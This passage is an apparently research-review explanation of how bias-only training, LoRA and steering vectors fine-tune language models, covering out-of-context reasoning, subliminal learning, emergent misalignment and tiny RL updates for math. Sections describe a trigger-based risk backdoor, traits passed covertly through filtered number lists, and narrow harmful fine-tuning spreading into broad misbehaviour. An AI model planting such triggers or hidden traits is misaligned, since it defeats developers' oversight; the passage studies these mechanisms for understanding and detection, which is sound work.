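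A 110-layer network trained this way reached 69.5% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with only about 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters trained. Guessing gives 10%, and full training gave 93.3%. An 866-layer version reached 82%. Training two randomly chosen weights per feature instead lowered accuracy by 17 to 21 percentage points, so the position of the trained parameters mattered as well as their number.

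The trained networks again worked partly by selection. Between a quarter and a third of the γ values ended up close to zero, and setting them to exactly zero didn't reduce accuracy. The method fell much further short on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even with 200 layers, the network had the right class among its top five guesses only 32% of the time. Training the last layer as well raised this to 57%, while training the last layer alone gave 2.7%. Retraining only the last layer can work far better when the features below it are already trained.

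### Bias-only fine-tuning of language models

BitFit trains only the biases of a language model that has already been trained extensively, along with a small classifier on top for each task. Ben-Zaken and colleagues tested it on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, BitFit had an average validation score of 84.2, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning. On the smaller version, training the biases scored 82.4, training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters scored 78.5, and keeping the model frozen scored 62.1.

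How closely BitFit matched full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. Full fine-tuning scored higher on the largest GLUE tasks, by about two points on one with 364,000 examples. On SQuAD, a question-answering data set, BitFit did better with few training examples but fell behind full fine-tuning with many.

Later work examined which biases are useful. In the attention layers of a language model, each token gives the other tokens scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors called values. The scores come from multiplying the token's query vector by each other token's key vector. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, worked out what a bias does in each place:

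- A key bias adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which leaves the weights unchanged.
- A query bias can change the weights, but only slightly when most of them are already close to zero or one.
- A value bias passes straight through the average, so the layer's output shifts by a constant vector.

In the smaller BERT, with little training data, training only the value biases gave an average score of 64.5, compared with 57.8 for query biases and 53.5 for key biases. So the most useful of the three, the value biases, add a constant at the point where they act, but as with a steering vector, their effect on the answer still depends on the input.

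Training only value biases sometimes worked less well than training more parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, value biases scored 65.8 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, while LoRA scored 74.3 with about 30 times as many trained parameters. The biases did better on some other tasks. When Huang and colleagues added value biases to LLaMA-2, which has no biases of its own, the results were within about two points of LoRA's on three tasks.

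Ben-Zaken and colleagues took BitFit's success as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge the model already has. BitFit's high scores fit that view but don't establish it, because Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of networks that had no earlier knowledge to expose, and those networks still learned to classify images. BitFit's strong results on small data sets are better evidence, since a few thousand examples are unlikely to teach a network English from scratch.

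We can't tell whether a network gives a constant answer, stores its examples or follows a rule just from knowing that only its biases were trained. That depends on the function it computes after training and on how much of that function's structure was already in the frozen weights. The same question arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to train steering vectors.

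## When fine-tuning a language model amounts to adding one vector

A LoRA update changes a layer's weights, so what it adds to the layer's output can depend on the input. In many trained models, however, it adds nearly the same vector for almost every input, as a change to the layer's bias would. This helps to explain several puzzling effects of fine-tuning.

### The algebra of a rank-one update

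Suppose a layer receives z and computes Wz. A rank-one LoRA update is the product of a column b and a row aᵀ, so the layer now computes

(W + baᵀ)z = Wz + (a·z)b

The update adds (a·z)b to the layer's output. If a·z is the same number c for every input, the update always adds cb, so it is a bias.

Whether a·z stays constant depends on what the inputs have in common. For example, each input might consist of two numbers, one that is close to 10 for every text and another that is 2 for text about finance and 0 for all other text.

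| Input z | a·z if a = (1, 0) | a·z if a = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice: (10, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Recipe: (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| News report: (11, 0) | 11 | 0 |

The financial text moves equally far with a = (1, 0) and a = (0, 5). The other texts move about as far with a = (1, 0) but not at all with a = (0, 5), so the second update affects only the financial text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, extend this to updates of any rank. If μ is the average input, then

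ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

where ΔW is the whole update. The term ΔWμ is constant, and ΔW(z − μ) varies with the input. The constant term's share of the average squared length of ΔWz measures how close the update is to a bias. In the table, that share is 99.8% for a = (1, 0) and 33% for a = (0, 5). A high rank does not prevent a high share. When Gröger and colleagues trained full-size updates without LoRA's rank limit, the constant term held 95% of the squared length, compared with 90% for LoRA.

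In the attention part of a layer, the effect of a rank-one update depends on which matrix it changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves this for a simplified form of attention. A rank-one update to the value matrix adds some multiple of the vector b to each token's value. Attention averages these values, so its output can also shift only by a multiple of b. A rank-one update to the query or key matrix instead changes the weights in the average. The output then moves towards whichever values gain weight, and these depend on the rest of the text. In the paper's experiments, query and key updates also needed larger parameter changes for a comparable effect on behaviour.

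Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derived a related correspondence for the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For small changes, a shift added after the MLP can account for changes to all its weight matrices, whereas a shift added before it misses the effect of changing the last one. But the shifts in their theory may depend on the input, so experiments are needed to find out how often a constant vector is enough.

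### Out-of-context reasoning

A fine-tuned model sometimes acts on a conclusion that no single training example states, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four cases in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

- **Risky or safe choices.** The model learns to pick the risky option in a range of scenarios, or always the safe one, without labels for which is which. The test is whether it then describes itself as risk-taking or cautious.
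- **Risk backdoor.** The model learns to choose riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test is whether it reports having a trigger.
- **Locations.** The model learns distances and directions between known cities and a codename such as "City 12345". The test is whether it can name the city and answer questions about it.
- **Functions.** The model learns inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name. The test is whether it can describe the function in words and code.

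Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either in every layer or in just one. Every method failed the test on the backdoor task. On the other tasks, one adapter in the best layer matched or beat adapters in every layer. On functions and locations, adapters in every layer learned almost nothing that carried over to the test, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these adapters overfitted the training set.

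The researchers ran the model on a training example and on an unrelated description of the battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vector that a single adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of both texts. They compared all 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly every pair scored close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions but used essentially one, though the vectors may still have differed in length.

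This result is less striking when compared with random adapters. Gröger and colleagues measured how closely the changes that LoRA makes to a model's internal vectors align with their average. On a set of 17 question-answering and classification tasks, trained adapters scored 0.91 and adapters with random weights scored 0.84. A language model's internal vectors seem to be so similar that even a random matrix sends them in similar directions. A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector and check whether the behaviour remains.

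Wang and colleagues obtained a single vector in two ways. First, they extracted one from the trained adapter by averaging the adapter's contributions or taking their main direction. On the functions task, extracted vectors could match the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised worse. Second, they froze the model and trained a vector from scratch. Trained vectors did at least as well as LoRA on every task except the backdoor.

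In the functions and locations tasks, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename, whereas a true bias applies at every token. The vector in these tasks therefore works more like a new meaning for one name than a change in the model's general disposition.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already has a representation of the relevant concept, such as caution or the city of London, which other parts of the network use. On this account, fine-tuning finds a vector that activates the representation, so everything the model can do with the concept becomes available at once. The risk task fits this explanation well. When they looked at which tokens the vector from a cautious model promoted most, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Kannada, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors for the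 other tasks were not readable in this way.

Results on the locations and functions tasks also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If training only had to turn "City 12345" into London, the obvious vector to add would be the model's average internal vector for "London" minus its average vector for the codename. Adding that difference in early layers works well, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it, and runs with different random seeds produced different vectors. Many vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works does not identify a unique location for the concept.

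### How a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour

The backdoor experiment failed as a test of self-description, but both the adapter and the trained vector learned the backdoor. On new prompts similar to the training prompts, the model almost always chose the risky option with the trigger and the safe option without it. The researchers added the same vector at the last token whether or not the prompt contained the trigger.

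Attention could explain why the effect of adding v depends on the trigger. Ignoring normalisation, adding v to the last token's internal vector h changes its query from Qh to Q(h + v), where Q is the query matrix. Its score for an earlier token with key k then rises by (Qv)·k. If the trigger's key aligns with Qv, the last token attends more to the trigger when it is present and takes in more of its value, which may point towards risk. Without the trigger, no such key is present. When Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This result fits the algebra, though they present it as preliminary evidence.

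Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar case in which a model chooses a wrong answer because the user suggested it. They took the difference between the internal vectors of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version fine-tuned as an assistant. Adding this one direction at an early layer made the base model choose the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 test prompts, compared with 78% for the assistant. A random direction had no such effect. The suggested option changed from prompt to prompt while the added direction stayed the same, so the base model must have used existing machinery to find the suggestion. The match with the assistant was only partial, because the shifted model also answered far fewer questions correctly when the prompt contained no suggestion (40%, against 79%).

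Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, found that constant shifts to an image generator's activations can have effects that depend on the prompt. They started from models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. For each one, they fitted a set of vectors that made the original generator imitate the improved version. The vectors differed between layers and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt. On six image models, they recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in score, including gains in rendering whatever words the prompt asked for. Since the vectors were fixed, the generator had to get those words from the prompt. When the researchers made the image tokens read the unshifted keys and values of the text tokens, most of the gain disappeared.

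For rendering words, averaging the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the internal vectors recovered only 22% of the gain, while the fitted vectors recovered 94%. A constant vector can therefore reproduce the result of training without being the average of those changes, and its success alone does not show that the changes were nearly constant.

### Which tasks a constant vector can teach

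Gröger and colleagues tested trained LoRA adapters directly, using 18 language models. Besides the 17 tasks, they trained nine behaviours. Four were general traits, such as answering in a particular language. Three were transformations, such as repeating the last word of the input. Two were arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a table of words, which the model could learn only from the fine-tuning data.

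For each adapter, they measured how much of its improvement survived when they kept only the constant part, and how much survived when they removed it:

| | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

The constant part alone was enough for most of the improvement in every row. On the tasks, though, the adapter does not depend on it. The varying part alone was also enough for much of the improvement there, and two other ways of removing the constant part left 84% and 75% of the improvement.

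The transformations need a different answer for every input, yet their constant part preserved more than the traits' constant part did. The model could already copy text and find a text's last word, so the vector only had to select the operation. The constant part preserved the least on the maps, where the model had no rule to select.

Training one constant vector per layer from scratch gave an average accuracy of 74.6% across models and tasks, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% without fine-tuning. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers in total, and the LoRA adapter contained 9.2 million.

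Gröger and colleagues conclude that the original model already contains the expertise and that fine-tuning only activates it. Their best evidence comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies from different points in its initial training. After the model had been trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods worked about equally well. The constant vectors became effective only as the model acquired the underlying ability. On science questions and several other kinds of task, neither method did better than always giving the most frequent answer until about the same point in training.

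The cipher complicates Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, because a constant vector trained on the arbitrary maps performed as well as LoRA even though the original model could not have known either map. They answer that the vector stores the table, while the model supplies the ability to use one. That seems right, but it means a constant vector's success does not prove that the model already had the particular rule. Biases can also store new information, as they did in the random networks that learned to classify images.

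### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything related to cats and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then often answers "cat".

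Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this as the student copying a steering vector. They computed a teacher vector, the average change in the model's internal vectors when an instruction to love cats replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes. During training, the student vector turned steadily towards the teacher vector. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

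Similarity alone doesn't show that either vector causes the preference, so the researchers tested whether each one was sufficient and necessary:

- Adding the student vector to the original model clearly raised its preference for cats.
- In the trained student, they restored the original model's component along the student vector and left everything else alone. This removed more than half of the preference.
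- A teacher with the teacher vector added, and no instruction about cats, produced numbers that passed on the preference.
- A teacher with the instruction but without the vector produced numbers that passed on almost none of it.

The vector therefore accounts for most but not all of the effect. Blank and colleagues note that it neither fully reproduces nor fully removes the cat preference in their main model, Qwen2.5-7B.

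Numbers can transmit a liking for cats because the vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. The student can predict those numbers better if its internal vectors shift the same way, and that shift also produces the liking for cats. Consistent with this, adding the teacher vector to the original model improved its predictions of the teacher's numbers, by about a third as much as the actual instruction did.

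This account also predicts when transfer should fail. The vector's effect on numbers depends on the model, so a student built on a different model should not pick up the trait. Students from the same model as the teacher named cats 68% of the time, up from 2%, while Qwen models of other sizes barely changed or named cats less often. A trait should also fail to transfer if its vector has no visible effect on the model. Of 16 animals tested, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no visible effect, and students acquired none of these preferences. Students even copied random vectors, with no recognisable change in character.

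The explanation does not cover every form of subliminal learning. A small image classifier can teach a student model to recognise digits through outputs unrelated to the digit classes. When Blank and colleagues trained only the student's biases in this setup, its accuracy stayed near chance.

Whether the preference transfers also depends on the training method. In the main experiments, it did not transfer with full fine-tuning or with plain gradient descent, even when plain gradient descent reached about the same loss as Adam, the usual optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient contains a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. A few LoRA parameters have much larger gradients, which dominate the updates in plain gradient descent. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so the weaker signal can accumulate.

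Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that neither LoRA nor Adam is strictly necessary for the preference to transfer. With 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with a rank-one adapter gave cats as its answer 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent transferred it with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of training steps.

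Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a small data set by memorising individual lists, but that this gets harder with every new list, while copying the teacher's shift is equally hard however many there are. A low-rank adapter has less capacity for memorising, so it should switch to the shared shift sooner. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

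### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A constant shift should also appear on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a shift in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating false claims about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors across the texts.

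When the researchers converted these averages into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding an amplified average back to the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a subliminal preference for cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked it but could question the models 50 times.

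Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making text about baking more likely. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried, and improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them. In the third, a small Gemma model, predictions on unrelated text got slightly worse, but replacing the components along other directions had a similar effect.

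Broad fine-tuning that turned a base model into a general chat assistant left little or no detectable trace, presumably because its training examples have less in common than those used in narrow fine-tuning. Results from narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary chat training.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying effect of the same kind, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with rank-one adapters in only nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing a misalignment direction extracted from one such model also suppressed misbehaviour in models trained with larger adapters and on different harmful data. Six of the rank-one adapters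 contributed to general misalignment, while two acted specifically on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

The spread from harmful data resembles the result of the risk experiment, where a model trained on individual choices came to describe itself as a risk-taker. That result looked like insight, but this one looks like a failure because the developers wanted a narrow change or none at all.

A general change and a conditional one can fit narrow training data equally well. Suppose every example contains reckless financial advice, and one model learns to be reckless about everything while another learns to be reckless only about finance. Like the shape and location rules for the stars and moons, the two models give the same answers on the training data and on held-back questions of the same kind. Training doesn't penalise the first model for being reckless about medicine, because none of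 the examples are about medicine.

Training can then make the general change more likely. In a rank-one update, each example changes a in proportion to its input z. For the financial text in the earlier table, z is (10, 2), so training moves a along (10, 2). The resulting push is proportional to 10 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 104 for financial text and 10 × 10 + 2 × 0 = 100 for a recipe. The recipe is pushed 96% as far as the financial text, although it never appeared in training. An update restricted to finance, a = (0, 5), has to be five times as long as the general update, a = (1, 0), to push financial text equally far.

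In real models, the general solution also seems easier to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high similarity between the internal shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts. For one model and one data set, they also tried 29 learning-rate schedules to reach a narrower solution. None combined an equal or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere.

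Unrelated training data can supply the missing penalty. If the push makes recipes harder to predict, training on a recipe moves the vector a in the opposite direction along (10, 0). If the two changes are equally strong, they add up to (10, 2) − (10, 0) = (0, 2), which is the part specific to finance.

Minder and colleagues tried this by mixing ordinary web text into 40,000 documents that taught false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. With two web texts per document, steering with the average difference no longer produced text noticeably closer to the fine-tuning data. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The web text may therefore have weakened what the models learned as well as confining it.

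Training can also penalize a model for departing from the original model's output probabilities. According to Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty in later work to train a model that misbehaved only in a narrow domain. But penalties don't always keep a change narrow. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, penalizing the size of the weight change made subliminal transfer stronger. In the finance example, the general shift needs a smaller weight change than the narrow one, which may explain this result.

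## Large gains in reasoning from very few trained numbers

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's mathematics even when it is allowed to change very little. In the usual set-up, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks only the final answers. Training then makes a solution y to problem x more or less likely according to

(r(x, y) − average r for x) × ∇ log p(y | x)

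where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability the model gives to y. Solutions that beat the average for their problem become more likely, and the others less likely. Nobody shows the model a worked solution. If all its attempts at a problem fail, every difference is zero and the problem teaches it nothing.

### One trained vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues used this method to train their steering vectors, one for each layer of a frozen model. In Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, that means 245,000 trained numbers instead of 14.7 billion. They measured accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and AIME, a much harder American competition. The averages, in per cent, were:

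| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors roughly matched full training on every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where they recovered about 70% of the gain.

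Part of the gain in the first row, which looks the most impressive, probably comes from how the model was prompted and graded. Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B got 0.9% of MATH-500 right, and the version with vectors got 57.5%. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) got 28.4% from the same untrained model, using a plain question-and-answer prompt and a grader that also accepts answers outside a box. Sinii and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers. About half of the apparent gain on MATH-500 could therefore come from presenting answers in the expected way.

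### What the vectors do in different layers

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a vector in one layer at a time to see how the vectors work. A vector in the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, because no later layer processes it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training this vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

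A vector one layer earlier worked better. In the Qwen model, it acted mostly through the last layer's MLP and hardly changed which tokens attended to which. It made the model more likely to write words such as "calculations" where it would otherwise have written "solution". It also made line breaks and the marks that begin a Python comment more likely. The researchers suggest that these choices may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

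By the time the shift from an early layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so the vectors did not all push in one common "reasoning direction". The vectors also depend on the network around them. Those trained in Llama-3.1-8B gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

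### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W. This splits W into separate patterns, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes to the output along another. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest patterns and changes W to

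W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The columns of V are the two input directions, the columns of U are the two output directions, and Σ holds the strengths of the patterns. Each P is a fixed, random two-by-two matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. Like other LoRA updates, and unlike a steering vector, this one makes a change that varies with the input.

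Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with an update of the same size. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

The size of the gain is less clear. The paper's text reports a score of 76% for the untrained model, which makes the gain 15 points. Its table reports 88.2% for the same model before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points. The table lists 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% were the right starting point for the comparison with supervised training, supervised training would have made the model worse. Morris and colleagues also took the table's untrained scores from other researchers' earlier work, so even the smaller gain may partly reflect a difference in testing.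 When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the untrained model with their own grader, it scored between 90.9% and 91.7%, which leaves almost no gain from training.

The effect is clearer in the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 43.5% on MATH-500 before training. Using a variant of TinyLoRA and the same grader throughout, Kulkarni and colleagues raised its score by 6.9 points with four trained numbers and by 16.9 points with 256. LoRA with 81 million numbers raised it by 28.5 points. For four numbers or fewer, the researchers could replace reinforcement learning with a search that tries different values and uses the results to choose the next ones. The search did at least as well on most of the base models.

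### What 26 bytes can contain

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the sentence "Think step by step, please", which might help a person who knows arithmetic but could not teach it to anyone. Those 26 bytes are 208 bits, enough to pick one of 2²⁰⁸ possible updates. A procedure for reading a word problem in English, choosing the operations and carrying them out would need far more than 208 bits. The random matrices cannot supply it either, because they have nothing to do with the task. Nearly all of the procedure must therefore already be in the frozen weights, and training finds a setting of the thirteen numbers that makes the model use it more often.

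This argument depends on how many bits the trained parameters can hold, and even a small share of a model's parameters can hold many. At 16 bits each, the 245,000 numbers in Sinii and colleagues' vectors take up 490 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a novel. The networks with random weights that learned to classify images had 32,000 trained biases, or 64 kilobytes at the same precision. In those cases, the size of the update does not rule out that training stored something new.

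Supervised training does worse with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning receives at most one useful bit per attempted solution, namely whether it was right. On GSM8K, with 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, that makes at most 90,000 bits. Supervised training also has to reproduce the wording of each worked solution, and they suggest that a tiny update wastes its capacity on such details. That seems plausible, but limited capacity can't fully explain the gap. Reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 numbers, so supervised training must have favoured other values because its loss rewards something else.

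So short an update also cannot store the answers to 7,500 problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this idea into guarantees about new problems. In the simplest bound of this kind, with 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems from the same source is lower than training accuracy by at most

√((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500)) ≈ 0.10

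or 10 percentage points. The guarantee fails if the frozen model had already seen the training problems.

### Sampling, format and length

If training only selects something the model can already do, the selected behaviour may be quite simple. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 43.5% on MATH-500 when it samples each token at random from its own probabilities, but 64.0% when it always takes the most likely token. Kulkarni and colleagues trained four numbers on similar problems, which raised the random-sampling score by 7.5 points and left the most-likely-token score unchanged. Training 16 numbers raised them by 14.8 and 4.6 points, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model pick its most likely token more often.

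In another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two trained numbers found by the search raised accuracy on GSM8K by 27 points. Part of this gain came from suppressing a fault that made the model repeat itself at the end of many answers.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a tiny update may also teach a model to write longer answers. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested whether length explains such gains. Without further training the base model Olmo-3-7B, they made every answer begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. They chose this opening from 20 candidates, a choice that takes less than five bits of information, by checking which one made the model's answers agree with one another most often, without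 using the correct answers.

The opening made answers longer, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but length accounts for only part of the gain. With some other openings, the answers were twice as long as these, yet the model scored lower than it did with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut off all answers at the same length, those that began with "Okay" still scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

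"Okay" has this effect because it begins 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's initial training. Wang and colleagues repeated part of that stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The model had learned to reason from the examples, and the opening word triggered that behaviour. Reinforcement learning triggered it more often by raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

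### Familiarity with the benchmark

Most of the largest gains come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama for the same performance, and they mention that Qwen's initial training may have included similar problems. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training four numbers or fewer changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. These models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems at first, so all four attempts at a problem usually failed and gave no training signal. LoRA still raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so these two models could improve, but not through so small an update.

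Leaked test problems cannot explain all of Qwen's gains. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, five months before the 2025 AIME took place. Sinii and colleagues' vectors raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on that exam from 3.3% to 15.4%, though Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved. Familiarity with the general kind of problem could still explain the gains. This explanation is a form of the elicitation hypothesis, since a model that has read many worked solutions has had the chance to learn how to produce them.

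### Larger updates and harder problems

Morris and colleagues also trained updates of different sizes on harder problems:

| Model | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
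| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All | 90.2 | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

For the Instruct model, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed more, and 392 numbers gave 70% of its gain. Full training added another 4 points on GSM8K and 13 on AIME, so larger updates may matter more on harder problems. The evidence is thin, however, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which makes 13 points a difference of four problems, and the results for no training and full training again come from other researchers.

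Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined token by token how reinforcement learning improves performance on hard problems. On 120 AIME problems, it had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of that gain. They then let the untrained model write, but substituted the trained model's token whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next one. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

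The later replacements depended on what the model had written so far. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule instead, after certain section headings, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. So a good opening is not enough on hard problems. A constant vector could still produce some of the later choices, because its effect also depends on the text.

### Eliciting a skill or creating one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do. One test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. The 2026 study *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, when always choosing its most likely token, solved only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME, where the untrained model solved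 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, each with 256 attempts per problem.

Allowing many attempts can make a base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A right answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' combination of the two models solved 67.5% of problems with 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, so the trained model's score understates how useful its choices were. The combination's lead over the base model was too uncertain to show that the combination could solve problems the base model could not.

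*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a paper from February 2026, argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already manage. Suppose a solution takes 50 independent steps. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts. Before training, the model could already do each step but almost never completed the whole solution, so whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on how one defines "new".

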